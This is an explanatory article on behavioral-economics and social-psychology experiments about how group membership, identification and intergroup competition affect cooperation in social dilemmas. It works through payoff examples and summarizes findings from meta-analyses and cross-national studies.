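# How group identity and competition between groups change cooperation in experimental social dilemmas

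## What is a social dilemma, and how do experimenters add groups to one?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person does best by not cooperating, but all do worse if nobody cooperates. A fishing fleet faces one when each boat gains by taking more than its share, but the stock collapses if they all do. The Cooperation Databank, a public catalogue of experiments on cooperation, defines cooperating as choosing what is best for the collective. *The Cooperation Databank*, the paper that introduced the catalogue, counts 2,636 studies from 1958 to 2017, with 356,283 participants in 78 societies.

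Outside the laboratory, the other party to a social dilemma is often a compatriot or a foreigner, a colleague or someone from a rival firm. Psychologists and economists study whether, and why, people cooperate more with their ingroup (a group they belong to) than with an outgroup (a group they do not belong to). They also study whether competition between groups raises cooperation within them. Their experiments add groups to a simple game with known payoffs.

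### The four basic games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each has 10 units and can either pass them to the other player (cooperate) or keep them (defect), and the experimenter doubles any units passed. Both players end with 20 if both pass and with 10 if both keep. If only one passes, that player ends with nothing and the other with 30. Whatever the partner does, a player ends with 10 more units by keeping than by passing, but two players who both pass end with twice as much as two who both keep.

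The public goods game extends the problem to more people. Players choose how much of an endowment to put into a pool, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally among them, whoever paid in. Take four players with 20 units each and a pool that doubles. Each unit in the pool becomes two, and a quarter of two is a half, so a unit returns half a unit to the giver and half a unit to each of the other three. A player's payoff is therefore

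payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.5 × (sum of all four contributions).

Each player ends with 40 if everyone contributes everything, and keeps 20 if nobody contributes. The table gives one player's payoff when the other three all do the same thing.

| | Other three contribute everything | Other three contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Player contributes all 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Player keeps all 20 | 50 | 20 |

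Keeping pays 10 units more in either column, as it did with two players. The dilemma exists whenever a contributed unit returns less than one unit to the giver and more than one unit to the group as a whole, so contributions don't have to be doubled.

In the trust game, an investor sends some, all or none of a sum to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, often by three, and the trustee then decides how much to send back. If the amount is tripled, 10 units become 30, but a selfish trustee will return none of them. Researchers treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness. In the simpler dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the division, so the game measures giving when the recipient can't reward or punish the giver.

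These differences matter because people can favor their own group for more than one reason. In *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015) sort the games by whether they measure preferences (how much a player cares about the other's outcome) or beliefs (what the player expects the other to do). Either can lead people to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game, or to send money as the investor in a trust game. By contrast, the trustee in a single round already knows what the investor did, and the dictator has nothing to predict. If people favor ingroup members in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game, expectations are the more likely cause. This is not certain, since a dictator may still worry about looking mean.

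### Conditional cooperation and why contributions fall

In a game played only once, a purely selfish player has no reason to consider what the others will do, because keeping the money always earns more. Expectations about others matter only to players who are willing to contribute more when others contribute more. Many people are willing to do this, and economists call it conditional cooperation.

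Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured whether people give more when others do. Their 44 students in Zurich played a four-person public goods game with 20 tokens each, in which each contributed token returned 0.4 to the giver. Each student first made an unconditional contribution, then filled in a table stating how much they would give for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. A die then picked one member of each group. That member's table set their contribution, based on what the other three had given unconditionally, so any entry could cost real money. Half of the students gave more as the others gave more. Thirteen, about 30%, wrote zero in every row. Another six matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more.

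Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, and only 11.9% of this group's entries were above the others' average. This tendency to give slightly less than others may explain one of the most regular findings in the field. When people play the game repeatedly, contributions usually start at 40–60% of the endowment and then drop quickly, according to *Nudge for (the Public) Good*. In a 27-round experiment reanalyzed in *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers*, the average contribution fell from 6.53 tokens in the first round to 1.64 in the ninth and 1.07 in the last. About a fifth of the participants were still giving something at the end.

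Cooperation can decay even when nobody is a free rider. If everybody gives 80% of what they expect from the others, and expects in each round what the others gave in the round before, a group that starts by expecting 10 tokens gives 8, then 6.4, then 5.1. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested this explanation with 140 participants who filled in the contribution table and also played ten rounds in groups that changed every time, stating their expectations as they went. Contributions fell in all six sessions. The players adjusted their expectations only part of the way toward what they had just seen, which makes the decline slower than in the example, but in simulations with the measured preferences, imperfect matching was still enough to produce a decline.

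A less flattering explanation is that players start out confused or hopeful and gradually learn that contributing loses money. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* supports this explanation. But learning cannot explain everything, because, as Fischbacher and Gächter point out, James Andreoni found in 1988 that contributions recovered when he restarted the game, and people who had only learned to keep their money would have gone on keeping it. Fixed preferences do not explain everything either. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) followed players' strategies through a repeated dilemma and found that a significant fraction of the conditional cooperators became unconditional defectors, while hardly anyone moved the other way.

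A group label can therefore raise contributions by leading people to expect others to contribute more, without making them care more about one another. It may also raise contributions in the first round but have little effect by the tenth, so a result from a one-round game may not hold in a longer one.

### Where the groups come from

Some experimenters use minimal groups, which are formed in the laboratory on a trivial basis and whose members have no contact or shared history as a group. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel reported the first studies of this kind in 1970 in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, in Scientific American. The first study used 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15 from Bristol, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. The boys estimated how many dots had flashed on a screen, and the experimenters told each one privately that he was, for example,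 an overestimator or an underestimator. In a second study, the labels referred to a preference for paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. The experimenters actually assigned the labels at random.

Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group. He could not award anything to himself. For each pair, he chose one column from a printed grid, in which the upper number of points went to one boy and the lower number to the other. Suppose the columns run from 7 points for the ingroup member and 1 for the outgroup member, through 13 for each, to 19 for the ingroup member and 25 for the outgroup member. A boy who wants his fellow group member to get as much as possible will choose the last column, which also gives the pair the largest total. A boy who wants his group to come out ahead will choose the first column, where his fellow group member gets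 6 points more than the outgroup member but 12 fewer than in the last column.

Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, summarized a decade of such choices. Participants reliably favored the ingroup, and they cared more about the size of its lead over the outgroup than about its absolute gain. Fairness also strongly influenced their choices. The basic task is not a social dilemma, since the boys were giving away the experimenter's money. In a later version, Turner had participants divide rewards between themselves and one other person, and they kept relatively less when that person came from their own group. Other researchers have since added minimal groups to the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, where favoring somebody costs the player directly.

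Critics suspected early on that the boys discriminated because the experiment hinted that they should. Tajfel and Turner replied that only a tiny minority of participants had any idea of the hypothesis, and that those few did not always act on it. This only partly answers the criticism, because participants can miss the hypothesis and still rely on the group label when the task gives them nothing else to go on. *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues this too, noting that the design removes merit, need and prior contact, which people ordinarily use to decide how to divide things.

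A newer objection is that the groups may not be needed. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, ran seven preregistered experiments with more than 1,400 people and no groups. According to the University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025), each participant chose between two paintings, estimated a number of dots or tossed a coin, then learned one other person's answer or coin toss and gave that person money. People gave 43.1% more on average when it matched their own.

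This complicates a 1973 experiment in which Michael Billig and Tajfel openly assigned people to groups at random, to rule out the possibility that participants were just rewarding others with similar tastes. If people count a matching coin toss as a similarity, random assignment does not rule out that they were rewarding similarity. But Billig and Tajfel found more discrimination between random groups than between similar and dissimilar individuals without groups, so the group label probably has an effect of its own.

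Natural groups avoid the artificiality of groups created for an experiment. *Identity and Institutions as Foundations of Ingroup Favoritism* reports an experiment on nationality with 3,236 people in 17 societies, and the Max Planck Institute's *How Parochialism and Altruism Shape Our Conflict Behavior* (2025) describes five studies with more than 1,100 participants, including soccer fans and supporters of political parties. Such groups mean something to their members, but they also come with stereotypes, old grievances and real differences in behavior. A player who trusts a compatriot more than a foreigner may therefore just be making an informed guess about how each will behave.

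A third way to make a group is to tie people's payoffs together. Four players who share a pool are already such a group, and an experimenter can strengthen the tie with a bonus that all members win or lose together. Shared payoffs are hard to separate from labels. A person who learns that she is in the Klee group may expect favors from its other members, so the label alone can create a kind of interdependence. Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*, note that researchers have recently doubted whether the two can be fully separated. Interdependence can also strengthen a label's effect. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, summarizes a review in which a sense of common fate made people in minimal groups discriminate more.

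### What experimenters vary

The most common manipulation changes the partner's group. Players are paired with an ingroup member in one condition and an outgroup member in another, and the difference in cooperation is called ingroup favoritism. This comparison alone cannot show whether players are being kind to the ingroup or unkind to the outgroup. Experimenters need a third condition, with a stranger whose group is unknown, to tell which is happening. The 17-society experiment included one. Treating outgroup members worse than these strangers is called outgroup derogation.

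Experimenters can also vary who knows about the groups. Under common knowledge of membership, both partners know each other's group and know that the other knows. Under unilateral knowledge, a player knows the partner's group, but the partner does not know the player's. The partner's label is the same in both cases, but under unilateral knowledge the player has no reason to expect nicer treatment as a fellow member, because the partner cannot tell that the player is one.

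Groups also differ in how much they appear to be a single unit, which psychologists call entitativity. Four people who wear matching shirts and share a name and a goal have much more of it than four strangers at separate computers. An experimenter can change these cues without changing any payoff in the public goods game.

Intergroup competition, in which one group's outcome depends on doing better than another group, usually changes the payoffs. For example, two groups of four might play the 20-unit game side by side, with a prize for every member of the group that contributes more to its pool. In harsher designs, a contribution to one group takes money from the other.

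These manipulations tend to occur together. Telling two players that they share a group normally changes both the partner's label and what the partner knows. A contest gives a loose collection of people a common goal, which makes them look more like a unit, and it may also put more money at stake. An experiment that changes several of these at once can show that groups matter without showing which part of being in a group caused the effect.

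Researchers compare results from games with different stakes by converting them into the effect size d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores around their average). If players give an average of 11 units to ingroup partners and 9 to outgroup partners, with a standard deviation of 5, then d is 2 divided by 5, or 0.4. With bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen gift to an ingroup partner would be larger than a randomly chosen gift to an outgroup partner about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if groups made no difference.

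## How much more do people cooperate with members of their own group?

People cooperate somewhat more with ingroup partners than with outgroup partners. The main estimate comes from *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014), a meta-analysis of 212 studies from 77 publications, which found an average difference of d = 0.32. The difference was 0.42 in social dilemmas and 0.19 in dictator games and similar situations.

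### What the average means in contributions

*The development of ingroup favoritism in repeated social dilemmas* (Dorrough, Glöckner and colleagues, 2015) reports the results of two experiments both as effect sizes and as units sent, so readers can see how the two measures correspond. The 168 participants, mainly students in Bonn and Erfurt, played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner. Ten partners came from the player's own city and university, and ten from the other. In each round, players could send any number of their 10 units, and the experimenters doubled whatever they sent. Players sent 0.70 units more to partners from their own city in one experiment (d = 0.21) and 1.01 units more in the other (d = 0.28).

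One standard deviation was therefore about 3.3 to 3.6 units, so the meta-analytic average of 0.32 standard deviations is about 1.1 units out of 10. Because gifts double, if two partners each send 1.1 more units, each ends up 1.1 units richer. The table applies the same conversion to the other estimates. It also gives the chance that a randomly chosen gift to an ingroup partner is larger than a randomly chosen gift to an outgroup partner.

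| | Effect size d | Chance that the ingroup gift is larger | Approximate difference, out of 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.32 | 59% | 1.1 |
| Social dilemmas | 0.42 | 62% | 1.4–1.5 |
| Dictator games and similar | 0.19 | 55% | 0.6–0.7 |

The last column is rough, especially for dictator games, where gifts may be more or less spread out than in a prisoner's dilemma.

The gap between 0.42 and 0.19 suggests that more than half of the favoritism in social dilemmas depends on the partner also having a choice to make. This is weak evidence on its own because it compares different studies, with different participants and groups, but other results from the same meta-analysis are consistent with it. People expected more cooperation from ingroup members (d = 0.41). They also favored the ingroup more when both partners chose at the same time rather than one after the other, and when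 both knew each other's group.

An average over many rounds can hide when favoritism appears. Dorrough and colleagues found that players sent only 0.05 units more to partners from their own city in the first round, but 1.65 units more in the last. The difference jumped after round 10, when players switched from partners in one city to partners in the other. In the first experiment, players sent 1.25 units *less* to partners from their own city in round 10 and 2.35 units more in round 11. Dorrough and colleagues think the switch made players compare the two groups, which a single label at the start had not done.

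The idea is interesting, but the evidence for it is thin. The jump was much smaller in the second experiment and could easily have been chance. The first-round figure has a margin of error of about one unit, so it barely conflicts with the 1.1 units that the meta-analysis implies.

Lane (2016), in *Discrimination in the laboratory*, collected 441 results from 77 studies of economics experiments and found statistically significant discrimination between groups in only about a third of them. But an experiment of ordinary size will often miss an effect as small as the one Balliet and colleagues estimate. If the true difference were d = 0.32 everywhere, and every study compared 50 people who had an ingroup partner with 50 who had an outgroup partner, only about 36% of the studies would find a statistically significant difference. Lane's result could therefore reflect either a small effect that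 is present in nearly all settings or a larger one that appears only in some.

### Does the effect appear everywhere?

Running one game in many places is the best way to tell these possibilities apart. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) did this online with 18,411 people. Each participant played a prisoner's dilemma 12 times, with a different partner each time and no feedback, and could send the partner up to 10 units, which the experimenters doubled. The partner was a compatriot, a person from one of 16 other nations, or a stranger of undisclosed nationality. For half of the decisions, the experimenters said they would publish the choice on a website under a pseudonym.

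Participants sent more to compatriots than to foreigners and strangers, by an average of d = 0.22. The difference was positive in all 42 nations and statistically significant in 39. The average is lower than the earlier meta-analysis's 0.32, but that meta-analysis found 0.27 for comparisons like this one, in which each participant met every kind of partner. When their choices were published, people were more generous to everybody but did not favor compatriots more strongly.

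Favoritism varied almost ten times as much within nations as between them, and Romano and colleagues stress how little the nations differ. Still, the national estimates range widely, from 0.05 in Peru and 0.06 in Hong Kong and Nigeria to 0.40 in Canada and 0.44 in Venezuela, though samples of about 400 people make each one imprecise. The researchers could not explain these differences. The rule of law, religiosity, kinship norms, past exposure to disease and the ease of forming new relationships all failed to predict where favoritism was high. Several of these factors did predict how much people gave in general, which ranged from 34% of the endowment in Japan to 49% in Bolivia.

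Most of the money in this study was hypothetical, which is a weakness when the subject is people's willingness to give up money. To test whether this mattered, Romano and colleagues randomly assigned participants in Brazil, India and Poland to play for real or hypothetical money, and found the same favoritism in both conditions. This result also eases the concern that participants, who met compatriots and foreigners in quick succession, guessed what the experiment was about and played along, because real money should make playing along less attractive.

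The national averages include people who gave less to compatriots than to others. In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) reanalyzed the same data and found that 48% of participants gave more to compatriots than to others, 32% gave less, and 20% gave both the same. Someone whose 12 choices vary at random will almost always give more to one side, and is as likely to favor foreigners as compatriots, so the 32% should not be read as the share of people who prefer foreigners. The 16-point gap between the two groups is more informative than the size of either.

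Another cross-national study found that favoritism toward compatriots varied much more between countries. In *Cross-national in-group favoritism in prosocial behavior* (Fiedler, Hellmann and colleagues, 2018), 915 people in Chile, Peru, Colombia, Venezuela and the USA played dictator games for real money. Each person divided 100 points, worth about a dollar, with one compatriot and three people from other countries in the study. On average, they gave compatriots 11.7 points more than foreigners. The difference was 11.0 to 14.1 points in the Latin American countries but only 2.8 in the USA.

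The countries differed mostly in how people treated foreigners. Between 49% and 63% of participants split the money equally with a compatriot, depending on the country, and Americans were no less generous to one another than Latin Americans were. With a foreigner, the share of equal splits fell by 18 to 21 percentage points in the Latin American countries and by 6 in the USA.

This is weak evidence that Americans favor compatriots less, because only 99 Americans took part and all their foreign partners came from poorer countries, which may have made them reluctant to take advantage. In the 42-nation study, where foreign partners came from a wider range of countries, the USA had an effect of 0.23, close to the world average. Peru's effect was only 0.05, although Peruvians had favored compatriots by 13.1 points in the dictator game. The game and the foreign partner's country evidently matter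 as much as the participant's own country.

The dictator results are also surprisingly large, given that dictator games have the weaker effect in the meta-analysis. Giving 11.7 points more out of 100 is about the same, in raw terms, as giving 1.1 units more out of 10. One reason may be that Fiedler and colleagues told participants they could end up as giver or receiver. They concede that this may have made people think about returning favors, which a dictator game should rule out.

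### Do people send and return more in trust games?

People favor members of their own group in both roles of the trust game. In one study by Romano, Gross and De Dreu, 400 people in Britain played the game with fellow Britons and with foreigners. As investors, participants had 5 units, worth 20 pence each, and the experimenters tripled whatever they sent. Participants sent about a third of a unit more to a fellow Briton than to others, and as trustees they also returned more to a fellow Briton.

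A trustee doesn't have to predict what the other player will do, so at least part of the favoritism must come from caring more about a compatriot's payoff or feeling more obliged to a compatriot. Real stakes do not seem to matter here either. In a trust-game experiment in Britain and South Korea, part of the 17-society study, favoritism was equal whether or not the players received real money, according to the 42-nation paper.

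### Are natural groups stronger than minimal ones?

In Lane's meta-analysis, discrimination was stronger between groups created in the laboratory, such as those based on a preference for Klee's paintings, than between ethnic groups or nationalities. It was strongest between socially or geographically distinct groups. In experiments that divided people by gender, participants favored the opposite sex, so sharing a category is not always enough to make people favor their own group.

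Lane distinguishes taste, a preference for benefiting one group, from statistical discrimination, which rests on beliefs about how a group's members usually behave. Taste seems to drive the strong effect of artificial groups, which makes sense because people have little experience of how lovers of Klee's paintings behave. With nationality, people have both feelings and beliefs, and these can conflict. For example, a person may feel closer to compatriots but believe that Swedes are more reliable.

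However, part of the difference may come from the tasks. According to the 2015 working-paper version of *Discrimination in the laboratory*, discrimination was much stronger when participants divided money between two other people than in any other kind of decision. This was Tajfel's original task, and favoring one's own group in it costs the participant nothing, unlike in a social dilemma. Much of the research on minimal groups doesn't measure cooperation. *Is in-group bias culture-dependent?* (Fischer and Derham, 2016), a meta-analysis covering 18 societies, drew on studies that used ratings, recognition tasks and allocations.

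Small changes in the set-up also alter how people in minimal groups behave, so a single figure for the minimal group effect means little. *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (Pechar and Kranton, 2017) reviewed experiments since 1970 and found some of the strongest evidence for the effect of priming norms, which means bringing a rule of behavior to mind before people choose.

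A fair comparison would put the same people through the same task with both trivial and meaningful groups. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008*, planned for more than 50 nations with over 200 participants in each, is designed to do this by comparing bias toward a minimal group with bias toward a compatriot and toward a first cousin. So far, the evidence supports only the claim that a trivial label is enough to produce favoritism and that a meaningful one doesn't reliably produce more.

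### Kinder to insiders, or harsher to outsiders?

Balliet and colleagues compared cooperation with ingroup members, outgroup members, and strangers of unknown group, and the results supported ingroup favoritism rather than outgroup derogation. In the 42-nation study too, the gap reflected extra cooperation with compatriots, and there was no sign that people singled out foreigners for worse treatment.

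The strength of this evidence depends on who players think a stranger is. In a study that spans 42 nations, a person of undisclosed nationality is most likely a foreigner. A player who assumes this will treat strangers and foreigners alike, however she feels about foreigners. The prisoner's dilemma is also poorly suited to detecting hostility, as Romano, Sutter and colleagues point out, because the worst a player can do is keep the money.

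*Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* (Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues, 2026) did find worse treatment of outsiders in an experiment with 287 people in Japan. The researchers told participants that a choice between paintings had placed them in the Klee group. Each participant then chose A or B with a Klee partner, a Kandinsky partner and a partner whose group was undisclosed. If both chose A, each received 200 yen. Choosing B paid 100 yen whatever the partner did, and choosing A when the partner chose B paid nothing.

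This game is a stag hunt, not a social dilemma, because a player who expects the partner to choose A does best by choosing A too. The only reason to avoid A is doubt that the partner will choose it, and A earns more on average whenever the chance that the partner will choose it is above one half. Group labels still affected choices: 78% chose A with an ingroup partner, 71% with a stranger and 66% with an outgroup partner. Participants' guesses about what the partner would do followed the same order. Favoritism can therefore occur without a conflict between self-interest and the common good. However, Imagawa and colleagues asked for the guesses only after each choice, so some participants may have adjusted their guess to fit their choice.

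The drop from 71% to 66% is unusual. Imagawa and colleagues did not predict it, know of no theory that explains it, and warn that it may have arisen by chance. Another possible explanation is that players treated an unlabeled partner as equally likely to belong to either group, since the figure for strangers is almost exactly halfway between the other two. The experiment would then show a 12-point gap between insiders and outsiders, but would not show how much of it came from kindness to insiders and how much from coldness to outsiders. However, if this explanation were right, other minimal group experiments should show the same halfway pattern, and the meta-analysis did not find one overall.

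### Do people also compete less with insiders?

Romano, Gross and De Dreu found that people fought members of their own group harder than they fought other people. They had expected the opposite, because people who simply cared more about their own group should be gentler with its members. Their main study had 12,863 participants in 51 countries, who played a contest for real money. An attacker and a defender each have 10 units and secretly decide how many to invest. Invested units are lost, so fighting always destroys money. If the attacker invests more than the defender, the attacker takes everything the defender has left. Otherwise, both keep what they did not invest. For example, if the attacker invests 5 and the defender 3, the attacker ends with 12 units and the defender with none. If neither had invested anything, both would have kept 10.

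Each participant made 27 decisions as attacker and 27 as defender. In each role, one opponent was a compatriot, 25 were foreigners and one was a stranger. Participants invested about 0.35 units more in attacking a compatriot than in attacking the others, and 0.28 units more in defending against one. The difference went in the same direction in every country, and investment fell as the distance between the players' countries grew. The researchers named this pattern after the "nasty neighbor effect" in animals, some of which fight neighbors harder than they fight distant members of their species.

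A repeat of the contest with 401 people in Britain produced the same result. In Kenya, where the groups were ethnic communities, 552 participants invested more in defending against members of their own group than against outsiders, but the difference in attack was small and could have been due to chance. A history of conflict between the communities did not change the results.

The 400 people in the British trust-game study also played the contest. On average they trusted fellow Britons more and attacked them harder, but how much more a person trusted Britons did not predict how much harder that person fought them. Those who identified strongly with Britain favored their compatriots more in the trust game but were no more or less nasty to them in the contest. These results are evidence against the possibility that people just enter bigger numbers when they see their own country's name, which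 would produce both favoritism in the trust game and nastiness in the contest.

Nastiness was associated with a feeling of competing with compatriots for scarce resources. This is a plausible motive, since a person's rivals for jobs and housing mostly live in the same country, but the evidence for it is mainly correlational. Rank also mattered in an experiment with 552 people in minimal groups. After a round in which everyone earned money, participants could pay to reduce other people's earnings. They punished lower earners more harshly if these belonged to their own group, and higher earners more harshly if these belonged to the other group.

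The effect is also narrower than its name suggests. Players were as likely to invest nothing against a compatriot as against a foreigner, so the rival's nationality affected how much they invested but not whether they invested. When participants in a dot-estimation contest could choose a political ally or a political opponent as their rival, they showed no preference for the ally.

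## Why does sharing a group make people more cooperative?

Two theories dominate the research. According to the social identity approach, people who see themselves as members of a group take on its interest as their own. According to bounded generalized reciprocity, people expect fellow members to cooperate with them and want a good reputation within the group. Someone can favor insiders for both reasons, so experimenters look for situations in which only one should apply.

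### Wanting the group to do well

The social identity approach grew out of Tajfel and Turner's work on minimal groups. In this account, a person first categorizes people, including herself, into groups. She then identifies with one of these groups, so that its character and standing become part of how she sees herself. According to Everett and colleagues, she begins to see herself as an interchangeable member of the group instead of a separate individual, which psychologists call depersonalization. If depersonalization is complete, she values another member's earnings as much as her own, and contributing to a shared pool no longer feels like a sacrifice. She also wants her group to compare well with others, because her self-esteem partly depends on it.

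In *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, Chen and Li (2008) estimated how much a group label changes what people want. Their 562 participants were mostly students at the University of Michigan. In the main version of the experiment, participants joined a Klee or a Kandinsky group according to which paintings they preferred, discussed two more paintings with their group online, and divided tokens between other people. They then played two-person games for real money and learned the results only at the end. A control group played only the games.

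The estimates come from the player who moved last, or who alone decided the outcome, and who therefore had nothing to predict. Chen and Li assumed that this player tries to maximize

w × (partner's payoff) + (1 − w) × (own payoff),

where the weight w may depend on the partner's group and on which of the two earns more.

| Partner | Weight on the partner's payoff when the player earns more | Weight when the player earns less |
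|---|---|---|
| Ingroup member | 0.474 | −0.008 |
| Outgroup member | 0.323 | −0.112 |
| Control (no groups) | 0.427 | −0.049 |

Chen and Li call the weight in the middle column "charity", and it was 47% higher for ingroup partners. A negative weight in the last column is "envy", meaning the player would give up a little money to reduce the partner's earnings. Envy was 93% lower toward ingroup partners, although it was small to begin with.

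In the prisoner's dilemma with doubled gifts, passing one unit costs the player 1 and gives the partner 2. With these weights, a player who is ahead values passing a unit at 2 × 0.474 − 0.526 = 0.42 if the partner is an ingroup member, and at 2 × 0.323 − 0.677 = −0.03 if the partner is an outgroup member. She is ahead as long as she passes less than her partner does. She will therefore pass as much as she expects an ingroup partner to pass, but no more, because passing more would put her behind, where she gives her partner's payoff no weight. She will pass nothing to an outgroup partner, though only by a narrow margin. Real players are less consistent, but the example shows why the two theories are hard to separate, because even someone who cares about ingroup members will keep her money if she expects them to keep theirs.

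The label also made players 19 percentage points more likely to reward an ingroup partner who had treated them well, and 13 points less likely to punish one who had treated them badly.

More surprisingly, the weights for outgroup partners differed more from the control group's than the weights for ingroup partners did. Relative to the control group, pairs from different groups also lost more in earnings than pairs from the same group gained. This looks like outgroup derogation, which the meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues did not find. But the control participants had no groups and went straight to the games, so their partners were not quite the same as strangers whose group is unknown.

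### Expecting help and keeping a good name

The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues developed bounded generalized reciprocity as an alternative. It builds on indirect reciprocity, in which Ann helps Bob, Carol hears about it, and Carol later helps Ann. This can sustain cooperation among people who rarely meet the same person twice, but they need some way of telling who takes part. Yamagishi proposed that people use group membership for this, without thinking about it.

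People therefore expect insiders, who belong to the same system, to cooperate. They also take care to look cooperative in front of insiders, who might otherwise exclude them. Labeling someone an outsider has neither effect, so people should treat outsiders like any other stranger.

Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization*, showed that groups whose members cooperate mainly with one another can emerge among agents who follow simple rules, such as "a friend of a friend is a friend," even when no groups exist at the start.

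Yamagishi argues that concern for reputation can explain cooperation even when laboratory choices are anonymous, as they often are. A person who helps because she wrongly believes others are watching loses only what she gave up for one favor, but if she keeps the money because she wrongly believes nobody is watching, she may lose her standing in the group and a great deal of future help. If she gives up c by helping, would lose L by being excluded, and has a probability p of being discovered if she keeps the money, then helping is the better choice whenever p × L is greater than c. If L is 50 times c, a 2% chance of discovery is enough to break even.

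People who help insiders by habit may therefore do better over a lifetime than people who try to work out each time whether they can get away with selfishness. They would then carry the habit into an experiment where it serves no purpose. Outsiders control less of a person's future, so being excluded by them does less harm, and people have less reason to develop a habit of helping them.

The argument is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can explain any favoritism under anonymity as a leftover habit. The theory is testable only if people rely less on the habit when it is clear that their reputation is not at stake. Experiments that hide the player's own group from the partner depend on this assumption.

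### Where the theories disagree

| Situation | Social identity approach | Bounded generalized reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| The choice is anonymous | Favoritism remains | Favoritism weakens or disappears |
| A player identifies strongly with the group | Favoritism is stronger | Identification makes no difference in itself |
| The player moves first and the partner can respond | Favoritism remains | Favoritism disappears, because the player can earn any partner's cooperation directly |
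| The player moves second | Favoritism remains | Only concern for reputation can produce favoritism |
| Other people will hear about the choice | No particular change in favoritism | Cooperation rises with insiders only |
| The partner is an outsider instead of an unknown stranger | Players may treat the outsider worse, to put their own group ahead | Players treat both alike |

The prediction that people who identify more strongly with their group will favor it more is less central to the social identity approach than it looks. *Cooperation and crossed categorization in a minimal group context* (Imada, Ito and colleagues, 2024) points out that Tajfel and his colleagues never directly made this prediction. Later researchers derived it from the idea that sharing a category makes its members attractive to one another. If measured identification fails to predict favoritism, that is evidence against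 this later version of the approach, but not necessarily against the original theory.

### Does the order of moves matter?

Yamagishi and Toko Kiyonari reported in 2000 that favoritism depended on the order of moves. According to Chen and Li's summary, participants in a version of the prisoner's dilemma cooperated more with ingroup members when both players chose at the same time. The difference disappeared when participants moved first and believed that their partner would see their choice before responding. Yamagishi and Kiyonari concluded that people stop relying on general reciprocity within the group when they can count on a direct response from their partner. If participants had cared more about ingroup members' payoffs, they should have kept cooperating more with them even when moving first.

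In a 2006 study, Brent Simpson told participants that their partner had already cooperated, then asked them to choose. They were more likely to return the cooperation if the partner belonged to their own group. Bounded generalized reciprocity cannot explain this through expectations, because participants already knew what their partner had chosen. Chen and Li's players were also more likely to reward ingroup partners for good behavior, across a larger set of games, and the British trustees returned more to fellow Britons.

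Each experiment's result is hard for one of the theories to explain, but the two results do not contradict each other. A first mover has a selfish reason to be generous to anyone who might return the favor, which may hide a preference for members of their own group. A second mover in a game played once has no such reason, so the preference is easier to see. However, Simpson's result does not rule out concern for reputation, since a second mover may not want to look ungrateful to a member of her own group. Both experiments also used deception. The other players did not exist, and any participants who suspected this may have behaved differently.

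### Does stronger identification increase cooperation?

Supporters of the social identity approach can point to experiments by Brewer and Kramer (1986) and De Cremer and Van Vugt (1999), which *Unbounded indirect reciprocity* (Romano, Balliet and Wu, 2017) cites as evidence that stronger identification increases cooperation within a group. Romano and colleagues did not find this effect in their own two experiments, which had about 600 people each. They told participants that a dot-estimation task had placed them among the "overestimators," then told half that they shared 95% of their lifestyle characteristics with other overestimators and the other half that they shared 45%.

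The first group reported identifying more with overestimators, but did not cooperate more or favor the ingroup more in either a dictator game or a public goods game. However, the manipulation only raised average identification from 2.03 to 2.33 on a five-point scale in one experiment and from 2.13 to 2.31 in the other, so even the participants with the higher scores felt little attachment. Such a small change could easily fail to affect behavior even if a strong attachment matters a lot.

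Chen and Li produced a larger change. Participants who had chatted with their group felt more than a point closer to it, on a ten-point scale, than those who had not. But behavior differed significantly in only one of the 24 games between the main version of the experiment and one without the chat. Groups formed by drawing colored slips from envelopes also had as much effect as groups that shared a taste in painting. Being in a group was enough to change behavior, and feeling closer to it added little.

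However, Imada and colleagues cite several studies in which people who identified more strongly with their group also cooperated more. They also describe a 2021 experiment with Americans and Indians in which identification predicted how much people gave in a dictator game but not whether they cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma. This would make sense if identification changes how much people care about one another, while cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends more on what they expect others to do.

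Even where identification and cooperation go together, cooperation may come first. De Dreu, Gross and Romano (2023), in *Group formation and the evolution of human social organization*, argue that identification cannot explain how strangers form a group, because there is no group to identify with until they have formed one. In their account, strangers whose interests happen to coincide start helping one another. Those who receive help return it, and those with a good reputation attract more partners. This produces a stable set of people who cooperate with one another, and they develop shared customs and a sense of belonging only after that.

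De Dreu and colleagues also describe a model in which each favor changes the receiver's preferences. If the benefit of being helped exceeds the cost of helping, the receiver puts more weight on the helper's payoff in the next round, similar to the weight w in Chen and Li's equation. A person could then come to care about her group for its own sake, as in the social identity approach, because its members had helped her.

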